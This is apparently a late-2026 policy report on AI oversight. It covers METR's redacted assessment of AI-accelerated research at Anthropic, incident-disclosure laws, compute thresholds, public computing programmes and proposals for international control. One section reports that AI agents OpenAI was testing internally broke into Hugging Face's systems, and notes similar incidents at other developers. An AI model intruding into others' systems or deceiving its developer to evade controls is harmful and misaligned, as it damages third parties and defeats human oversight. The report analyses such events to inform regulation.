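METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most revealing result of such access so far. It examines how much AI is speeding up the development of AI. The pace of development directly affects security, because if models improve twice as fast, defenders have about half as long to prepare for each new level of hacking skill.

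The METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of roughly two or three full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says they didn't ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

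Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Part of the evidence was an index combining scores from many benchmarks, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

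METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October, but called this substantially uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even with that help, a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run.

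METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information for this assessment, a much broader right than the narrow redactions it described in October.

Readers could check the method and argue with the assumptions behind the index. METR also gave them a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so they knew roughly what was missing. They could not check the scores of unreleased models, which only Anthropic can run, and those scores make a large difference. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could still argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once with Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. He finds that reading impossible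 once the internal models are included.

Anthropic also redacted analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow its research. Readers can therefore see an estimate of the current pace but have little basis for judging whether it will last. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said it redacted confidential details because competitors could use them to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is respectable, since publishing methods for faster AI research would probably speed up the race that worries METR. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which purpose explains a particular redaction.

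An official with a duty of secrecy could read the evidence without passing it to OpenAI or Google. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would at least let someone other than METR and Anthropic judge the withheld material, though members of Congress would need technical help to interpret it.

In one case already, the private evidence was less reassuring than the public version. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic called an overall speed-up above two "plausible". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)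 agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this judgment on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

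### What California, New York and the European Union require

A law can require a developer to tell officials things it would prefer to keep private. California, New York and the European Union have such laws for the largest models. Illinois has passed one too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
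| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Added duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes | Yes | No revenue test |
| What developers report | Critical safety incidents and summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Critical safety incidents, stating whether internal use was involved | That a model has passed the threshold, and serious incidents |
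| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new state office | European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |

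Under SB 53, large developers must publish a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a transparency report for each model they release. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the bill sets no standard for the contents of these documents. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and reduce the risks.

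SB 53 has one requirement that covers risks inside the laboratory. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It does so through a confidential channel described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The word "any" considerably weakens this duty. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on an assessment and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, a company has a reason to assess less carefully or not at all.

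New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then rewrote much of it to match California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley, the act defines a critical safety incident as California does but gives developers 72 hours to report one, instead of California's 15 days. The report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the event was associated with internal use, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

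DIGIT opened registration for large developers on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that point, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and protect it against theft. These duties go well beyond disclosure, but the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act would probably not have covered OpenAI's prototype, which the company never meant to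 sell.

Secrecy makes all this hard to judge from outside. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee responsible for the subject, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

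### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers base thresholds on training compute because a developer knows the figure before anyone has tested the model, and often before training begins. The cluster of 100,000 H100s in the earlier calculation would pass the European threshold in three days and reach 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Developers don't use that much compute by accident, so university groups and small companies avoid the paperwork.

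The count is also one of the few facts in these laws that an outsider could check. A compute provider can estimate it roughly, but none of the three laws gives providers the task of checking it.

Training compute is a crude measure of danger because scaling laws don't predict when a model will learn to break into a computer. As algorithms improve, more capable models will also fall under a fixed compute threshold. METR's finding at Anthropic is consistent with this, since the models began improving faster even though the growth of training compute had not sped up. A developer can also use distillation to give a small model some of a large one's abilities with little compute.

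The count also leaves out the computing a model uses when it runs. In the July tests, OpenAI let its models reason for far longer than its paid products allow, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Longer reasoning can let a model solve harder problems without changing its training total.

New York's lawmakers made the RAISE Act depend less on compute. The original version applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version dropped the cost test. It also identifies "large" developers by revenue instead of compute, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Revenue is easy to audit but has little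 to do with danger. A well-funded laboratory with no product could train an enormous model and avoid the duty to publish a safety framework, though it would still have to report critical incidents.

Testing models directly for dangerous skills, as the American government now does under Trump's order, avoids most of these errors. Officials still need a way to choose which models to test, and a compute threshold works well enough for that. It works much less well as the only condition for a legal duty, because all models below it go unexamined.

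### Who learned of the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. Two OpenAI models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and the research prototype. The table shows how the news spread.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face learns of an intrusion by an AI agent | Its own security team and AI tools |
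| 16 July | The public learns of the intrusion, but not who was responsible | Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI learns that its own agents were responsible | An internal alert, then its own investigation |
| 21 July | The public learns that OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI |
| 10 August | The public learns that the incident was not reportable under SB 53 | A California official, at a hearing |
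| 26 August | The public gets two detailed accounts | OpenAI, and METR with Redwood Research |

The public first learned of the breach from its victim, Hugging Face, whose *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out five days before OpenAI's statement. Hugging Face had also told law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the intruders.

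OpenAI then told more people than the law required. It published updates on 28 and 29 July, notified the owners of other services that its models had used, brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and briefed its Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2026). But it chose what to disclose and when. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key records with little success. California's attorney general announced an investigation.

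No disclosure law contributed to any of this. California, New York and Illinois define four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require injury, death or enormous damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the attack might meet some of these conditions but probably not all, and that the increased risk was the hardest to meet.

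Jonathan Snow of the governor's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The state gave this answer sixteen days before the outside investigators published the fullest public account of how the models had behaved. New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference if officials there had interpreted the same definition the same way.

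Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's statement. SB 53 did not cover those incidents either, according to Mission Local. It also did not cover a May incident in which, Reuters later reported, autonomous OpenAI agents had taken over a German website. These cases became public because they affected another organisation, a journalist found out or the developer disclosed them. If a model misbehaves entirely inside its developer's own systems, there is no outside victim to report it.

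OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of anything that changes officials' understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected capability or a serious security failure, even if nobody has been hurt. Most reports could be brief and periodic, with a short deadline for emergencies. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate and to update the definitions as the technology changes. Officials would have to read many short reports about harmless incidents, but that is much better than missing a dangerous one.

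Officials would also need to pass the reports on. SB 53 lets the state forward them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Arnold and Llerena write that the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign governments that sign an agreement to protect it. Under such an agreement, American officials might learn from the Commission about a risk at an American company.

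## Publicly owned computing in Europe and the United States

In every case so far, the frontier models ran on privately owned chips, and outsiders could use them only if a company agreed and, for a while, only if the US government did too. A government with enough chips of its own might depend less on both. The European Union plans up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres for which it hopes to raise about €30 billion, but private consortia will own them. The United States has the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which lets researchers use shared machines for free but has very few modern chips. Neither programme therefore gives a government much computing power of its own.

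### The gigafactory tender

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which buys supercomputers for the EU and national governments, opened bidding on 30 July 2026. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) describe two sizes of site, each built in two phases.

| | Medium sites | Large sites | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Minimum chips in the first phase (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 each | 40,000 each | 220,000 |
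| Minimum chips after the second phase | 75,000 each | 100,000 each | 600,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million each | €200 million each | €1 billion |
| EU money, second phase, at most | €400 million each | €800 million each | €4 billion |

Only the first €1 billion of the EU's share is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. National governments must at least match that share, which brings the public total to as much as €10 billion. The Commission expects at least €20 billion more from private investors, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

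Each consortium builds, equips and runs its own site, and public buyers pay for computing time over five years once the site opens. EuroHPC JU limits the EU's purchases to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and matching national money would raise the public share to about a third. To draw the full €5 billion, the seven consortia would have to spend about €29 billion on equipment (5 ÷ 0.17). The price of computing time also has to cover buildings, electricity, staff and profit, so the public will probably get less than a third of the capacity.

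Europe has publicly owned AI machines, but they are smaller. EuroHPC JU supports 19 "AI Factories" in 16 countries, a €2.6 billion investment, according to its slides from an information session. It will own Discoverer++, a new supercomputer whose notice is reproduced in Bidfix's *Acquisition, Delivery, Installation and Hardware and Software Maintenance of Discoverer++ AI Supercomputer* (2026). JUPITER, the most powerful machine in an AI Factory, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents.

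Companies from any OECD country, including the United States, may join a gigafactory consortium. But the lead member must be under European control, and either its staff or the host's must run the critical systems from inside the EU. Amazon, Google or Microsoft could also rent part of a site and resell it. Their services there could be exempt from most of the sovereignty rules, such as the requirement to keep data in the EU, but not from the screening of users.

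Each government decides how to use the time it buys. France has promised to order €100 million of capacity for its public administrations, including research and hospitals. At first, half the public time at medium sites and 40% at large ones will go to ready-made services, such as models the operator has already installed, which suit local government offices better than research laboratories. If a public user needs a large part of a site at once to train a model, the operator only has to provide it "on a best-efforts basis". The operator sells the rest of the site's time. A public governance body must approve any contract with a non-EU customer that might endanger the EU's security, and it monitors what kinds of users each site has.

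None of the seven sites has been chosen yet. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) set a deadline of 3 December 2026 for the large sites. EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit their money. Winners must open within 18 months of signing a contract, so the first phase may not be running until late 2028.

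### The National AI Research Resource

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, started NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making it permanent, GovExec (2026) reports. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that on 1 September NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The money pays for coordination, a website and help for users. It cannot be spent on machines, according to GrantExec's summary of the funding call, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

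The slides *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) list the resources available in January 2026. Five federally supported systems had 608, 456, 136, 80 and 80 H100-generation GPUs, 1,360 in total. About 2,100 older Nvidia GPUs would add only around 400 H100-equivalents. NAIRR can allocate less than this total because some of these systems also serve other research programmes.

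University computing centres run most of these machines, and companies donate further capacity. Voltage Park announced a gift of one million hours on H100s, the equivalent of 114 chips running for a year, in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*. Nvidia, Amazon and Google had also offered cloud time, but by January 2026 their offers were on pause.

Researchers apply with a proposal of up to three pages. At least two reviewers assess it, and a committee matches successful proposals to machines. The process takes up to three months. Users must work in the United States, finish within a year and publish their results openly. Every organisation that supplies resources has a representative on the matching committee. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can keep their proposals hidden from the companies, but those who ask for credits to use Anthropic's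 or OpenAI's models apparently cannot, even if they plan to test those companies' claims.

NSF counts more than 800 research projects since the launch. Congress has not yet put NAIRR into law. A House committee has approved a bill to do so, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026), and MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties have introduced their own version. Like the other pending AI bills, both lapse when this Congress ends in January. A law would not guarantee funding. *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025), from CRA, an association of computing researchers, warns that if Congress created the programme without funding it, NSF would have to pay for it from its existing budget.

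| | EU gigafactories | NAIRR |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | €1 billion firm from the EU, up to €10 billion with later phases and national shares | $35 million over five years for operations; separate federal support for the machines |
| Chips | At least 220,000 H100-equivalents, later 600,000 | 1,360 of the H100 generation, plus older ones |
| Owner | Consortia of companies, investors and sometimes public bodies | Mainly university and federal computing centres; companies own what they lend |
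| Operator | A host that each consortium appoints | Each centre, with San Diego and Texas coordinating |
| Who allocates time | Governments for the share they buy, the operator for the rest | Reviewers and a committee of providers |
| Status in December 2026 | Bidding | Operating |

### The scale against private spending

Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). DW (2026) puts the gigafactories' €30 billion at $34 billion.

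220 + 205 + 170 + 145 = $740 billion

34 ÷ 740 = 4.6%

At that rate the four companies would spend the whole gigafactory budget in 17 days. This comparison understates the gap, because it sets several years of European money against one year of American money. The contracts last up to six and a half years, and $34 billion spread evenly over that time is $5.2 billion a year, or 0.7% of what the four companies planned for 2026. If the consortia spent it all within three years, it would be 1.5% a year. But the companies' figures cover everything they build, including Amazon's warehouses, so the gap in AI computing alone is somewhat smaller, though still very large.

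The chips give a similar picture. By Epoch AI's median estimate, Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| Public chips | Number | Share of Google's stock at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's modern GPUs | 1,360 | 0.03% |
| Gigafactories, first phase | 220,000 | 4.4% |
| Gigafactories, second phase | 600,000 | 12% |

The consortia may build more than the minimum, but Google will also add chips. If its stock of chips doubled every year, which is slower than the world total has been growing, it would reach about 40 million by the end of 2028. The second phase's 600,000 chips would equal 1.5% of that, and they would probably not all be running by then.

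### What research, testing and a public rival would each need

Whether such a programme is too small depends on its purpose. "Sovereign" or "public" AI covers at least three goals that need very different numbers of chips, though politicians often speak of it as one goal.

Giving researchers access takes fairly few GPUs. As part of NAIRR, Nvidia has offered at least four of its DGX systems for at least a month, according to AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*. A DGX system normally holds eight GPUs, so four systems hold 32. If 10,000 research teams a year each got 32 GPUs for a month, they would keep 10,000 × 32 ÷ 12, or about 27,000 GPUs, busy all year. One medium gigafactory could nearly supply that many in its first phase. NAIRR has reached about 900 teams and educators in two and a half years. Giving each of them 32 GPUs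 for a month would have kept about 960 GPUs busy over that period, close to the number NAIRR has.

Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities takes fewer chips still. A tester only runs the model, while training takes roughly three times as much work per word and covers trillions of words, far more than a test does. OpenAI's search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 was unusually large, but it would have taken only about 8 × 10²³ operations even if its A100s had run at their full 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations a second. That is less than 0.2% of the estimate for training Grok 4. A public institute would need about 970 A100s, or about 300 H100-equivalents, to repeat the search in a month. Ten such projects at once would need about 3,000 H100-equivalents.

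The institute would lack the models themselves, because public chips cannot run Claude or GPT without the weights, which the developers keep. Testers can learn a good deal by sending questions through a company's ordinary service, but the company sees the questions, decides which version they reach and can end the access, as Britain's AI Security Institute found when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without showing it the model first. With the weights, testers could keep the version fixed, study its internal workings, and retrain a copy to stop it refusing requests, which would show what a thief could get the model to do.

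Making a second copy of a model's weights gives thieves another copy to target. The gigafactories seem a poor place to keep one, because they will have many commercial customers and EuroHPC JU does not require them to handle classified information. A small, isolated public cluster would be safer. Testers could also work on the developer's own machines, as METR did at Anthropic, and would then hardly need public chips. For independent testing of closed models, the Commission's new powers under the AI Act may therefore matter more than the gigafactories. But any university with enough chips can download an open-weight model and test it.

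Training a public rival to the leading models is much harder. Suppose a large gigafactory devoted all of its 100,000 H100-equivalents to a single training run and achieved 40% of their peak speed. A run the size of Grok 4's would take:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days

The run would take about seven months on a third of the site. It would take nearly 15 years on NAIRR's 1,360 modern GPUs, even if those GPUs could work together as one cluster.

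Seven months seems feasible, but a large site might not reach full size until 2029, four years after Grok 4 came out. Developers also need computing power for experiments. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's total compute, the half used for research and training was roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is more than the planned minimum for all seven gigafactories combined, and OpenAI's supply has been growing quickly.

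| Aim | Rough need (H100-equivalents) | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Research access for 10,000 teams a year | 27,000 | Technical support and fair selection |
| Ten large safety tests at a time | 3,000 | The weights, or a copy the testers control |
| Matching OpenAI's research and training at the end of 2025 | 870,000 | Data, leading researchers, and a budget that keeps growing |

The gigafactories could therefore serve a very large number of researchers and let European companies train useful models, but they are too small and come too late to produce a public system that matches the leading American ones. NAIRR can support academic projects and some testing. A government that mainly wanted computing power for testing could buy 3,000 chips for about $100 million at the H100's launch price, less than a tenth of what the EU has already committed.

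### The case for public capacity

The best argument for public computing is that it would let people without a stake in the result check what developers say. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that researchers may be formally free to study frontier systems but lack the computing to reproduce or challenge claims about them. Donated cloud credits help, but they can draw research towards topics that suit the donor's platform and make results harder to reproduce. Marciniak thinks universities need enough computing to test claims and develop alternatives "without dependence on the firms being evaluated", though not that they are entitled to unlimited computing. The paused offers at NAIRR are an example of this dependence, since a researcher cannot plan several years of work around a gift that the company may suspend.

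In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) draws on Elinor Ostrom's research into how communities manage shared fisheries and irrigation, and counts NAIRR and EuroHPC as pools of computing that could be governed in a similar way. One of Ostrom's principles is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Neither programme goes that far. NAIRR's new operations centre will set up a user forum, but NSF and the providers still decide. In Europe, the users of a gigafactory will have even less say than the consortium's investors. Shared public machines have still produced results, and Garrido-Merchán cites BigScience, a research collaboration that trained openly licensed language models with publicly granted access to supercomputers.

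Public capacity would also reduce the disruption from a cutoff like the one in June. A hospital or ministry could have moved some of its work to an open-weight model on publicly owned chips in Europe, without competing for commercial cloud space. This would not have restored Fable 5, because Anthropic had the weights, but having a fallback is a good reason to keep some public capacity ready, even if the model on it is less capable.

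### Ageing chips and American suppliers

Chips age quickly, and public agencies are slow to buy new ones. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that NAIRR's first machines equalled about 5,000 H100s. One supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5% of that capacity, and its owners planned to retire it in October 2024. Even with newer machines, the GPUs on the January 2026 list came to less than half the 2024 figure.

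By buying computing time, the EU avoids being left with old hardware, but it still bears part of the risk that the chips become outdated. Bidders have to quote a price for each type of chip for the whole contract, so public users may still be paying 2028 prices in 2033. In the second phase, the price for a given amount of performance is not allowed to rise, but that is a weak guarantee because this price normally falls. A contract that cut the price in line with the market would protect taxpayers better, though bidders would want more money at the start. Old chips are less of a problem for research and testing than for training a rival model, because they can still run tests.

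The objection about dependence is harder to answer because the chips will still be American, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. EuroHPC JU encourages bidders to add European chips in the second phase and wants European software in operation within four years of opening, but Europe has no chips equal to Nvidia's. Owning or renting chips on European soil still gives some protection. An American company can close a customer's account in minutes, but taking back an installed chip would be much harder. Washington could block replacements and spare parts, but this would do its damage over years rather than hours.

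Private operation creates a second dependence. The operator controls the machines from day to day and has promised only its best efforts when governments need a large block of computing time. The public governance body can refuse a change of ownership, which would stop a consortium from selling a site to an American cloud company, but that power would not help a ministry that needed the chips at short notice.

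### Politics and subsidies to incumbents

Governments may put computing centres where doing so will win votes, or give computing time to favoured projects. EuroHPC JU tried to prevent vote-seeking in the choice of sites. Under its guidance before the tender, independent experts evaluate the bids and national governments have no role in evaluation or selection. But a site can win only in a country that has offered money for one, so governments still decide which places can compete. Five countries offered to host medium sites and five others to host large ones. Each government later allocates its own share of the computing time, by a method it chooses. A published list of users, like the one NAIRR keeps of its projects, would make favouritism easier to spot.

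NAIRR's peer review reduces politicians' influence over individual projects, although NSF sets the priorities and Congress sets the budget. Weak funding threatens NAIRR more than political favouritism does.

The most serious complaint against the gigafactories is that public money could subsidise the American companies whose dominance the programme is meant to reduce. In *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the digital policy group Open Future points out that operators must find customers for most of their capacity, and that the customers with enough demand will probably include these companies. Public purchases would then help finance data centres for Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Open Future also questions whether Europe will need very large sites, since building them steers European AI towards projects that use them.

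EuroHPC JU has a reasonable answer to part of this. A half-empty site would waste public money, and a large customer in the early years could keep it open until European demand grew. Bidders must also explain how they will gradually bring in more European users. In March, the German AI industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) asked EuroHPC JU for stricter rules that would exclude any consortium in which a non-European cloud company had a dominant position and give European users priority. The requirement for a European-controlled lead member partly meets the first demand, but a company can dominate a site as its largest customer without owning any of it. A cap on the share of capacity that one customer may rent, falling each year, would address this more directly than a promise to diversify. It might also deter bidders who need a contract with a hyperscaler to get a bank loan.

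## Proposals for jointly run AI computing and international inspection

Governments that cannot match private spending alone could pool their money and train frontier models together. They could also leave the training to companies and send inspectors to check how the companies use their chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, dated September 2024 and posted online in July 2025, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield combines the two ideas in a plan modeled on the international control of nuclear technology. The plan has four parts: a regulator in each country, an international inspectorate, an agreement on who may buy advanced chips, and a joint project to train frontier models. In each case, the main reward for taking part is access to chips.

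### Belfield's four institutions

A domestic regulator would learn of a frontier training run before it began. The developer would submit a risk assessment and might eventually need approval, as a company does before launching a rocket. Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres used their chips. Independent testers would examine the model during and after training, and the regulator could hold back the model's release if the results were bad. A company that refused to take part could not build up a large stock of the newest chips.

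Belfield thought governments had already taken the first steps, partly because President Biden's 2023 order made developers report large training runs. Trump revoked that order four months after the paper's date. The American review that replaced it is formally voluntary, so the United States is now further from this part of the plan than when Belfield wrote.

An International AI Agency would make the national rules consistent and check that countries followed them. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Belfield expects the AI agency to grow out of national safety institutes that share test results, and to visit data centres only much later. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but did not settle its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s.

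The agency would have little power without the Secure Chips Agreement, Belfield's counterpart to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would sell large quantities of the newest AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Few governments would have to join at first, because the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A registry of chips could start with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, the last registered holder would be responsible.

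By restricting chip sales, this agreement would control developers much more effectively than a landlord can by ending a lease. A developer that loses one data centre can rent another, but if every supplier country refuses to sell it chips, it has no other source. Stockpiling would not help for long, since chips become outdated within a few years. Belfield admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling, and that countries outside it might resent it as many resent the nuclear treaty.

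The most ambitious part is a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership", in which the American government, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme. Allies share the cost of that programme and get different levels of access, while the United States gets the best capabilities first. The partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance and build its cluster in the United States, where American security agencies would guard it. Members could use the finished model remotely, or licensed organisations in each country could hold copies of the weights.

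If a pilot went well, chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it. Private developers would get the chips a generation later, so they would lack the hardware to train a frontier model even though no law would forbid it.

Cost was one of Belfield's main reasons for a joint project. Belfield wrote that by 2030 a frontier cluster might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, enough to force even the largest companies to risk their future on it. But four American companies planned about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone. This weakens the cost argument, and the case for a joint project now has to rest on safety and legitimacy.

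Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse, but second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgements, not measurements. The high ranking for legitimacy is hard to reconcile with Belfield's expectation that Washington would make the final decisions while allies were "notified or consulted".

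### A European research centre or a national project

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, exists because no single European country could easily afford its machines. Sastry and colleagues point out that people use "CERN for AI" to mean a centre that trains frontier models, one that works on public goods such as clean energy, or one that studies only safety.

The most developed European proposal, *Building CERN for AI* by the think tank CFG, puts the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. The EU plans to spend about the same on its gigafactories, but will divide the money among seven sites with no common research programme. *The European Commission is playing with words*, a viewpoint article in Science|Business, argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short and that Europe needs a single pan-European research centre.

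CFG wants representatives of the member governments to control the centre's strategy, while companies would only advise. The centre's scientific leaders would run it day to day. At least a quarter of its computing and staff budget would go to basic research, such as finding out what happens inside a model. The founders would be EU and neighbouring countries, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Countries that joined later could become partial members without access to the most sensitive work.

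CFG also proposes that the centre publish its models' weights while the models are fairly safe, license them to approved companies as the risks grow, and finally keep them in-house and only answer users' requests. This order is sensible, but the centre could not take back published weights, so it would have to recognise the first unsafe model before publishing it. The centre could give Europe its own model and better safety research, but American developers would be free to carry on as before, and Europe would gain no say over Claude or GPT.

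*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes making a joint centre the only place in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Member governments would require cloud companies to block every other training run above a fixed size, and the paper suggests 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach that limit in about seven hours, and training Grok 4 took roughly 500 times as many operations. The limit looked strict in 2023 and would now outlaw much of the existing industry. The paper does not address whether governments could agree to such a ban.

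Supporters of a national project want one government in charge. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. *The Project*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's manifesto *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the American government will end up "at the helm" and that the leading laboratories will merge more or less voluntarily.

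A government that nationalised AI companies could impose stricter security than the companies can, and it would not have to negotiate with allies. But Belfield thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely, because the government would have to either buy the companies for trillions of dollars or seize them and face years of legal and political resistance. Rival countries would also have more reason to fear a nationalised project, because one leader could secretly turn it against them.

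| Proposal | Owns the chips | Holds the weights | Grants access | Receives risk reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulator | Companies | Developers | Developers, unless the regulator blocks a release | The regulator and independent testers |
| International AI Agency | Companies | Developers | Developers and national regulators | The agency and national safety institutes |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Companies in compliant countries | Developers | Supplier governments, for chips only | The agency, on compliance |
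| Allied partnership | The partnership | The partnership, perhaps also licensed organisations | Mainly the US government | Participating governments; rivals might see redacted results |
| CFG's research centre | The centre | The centre, until it licenses or publishes them | The centre's leaders, under rules its members approve | The members' board and its expert advisers |
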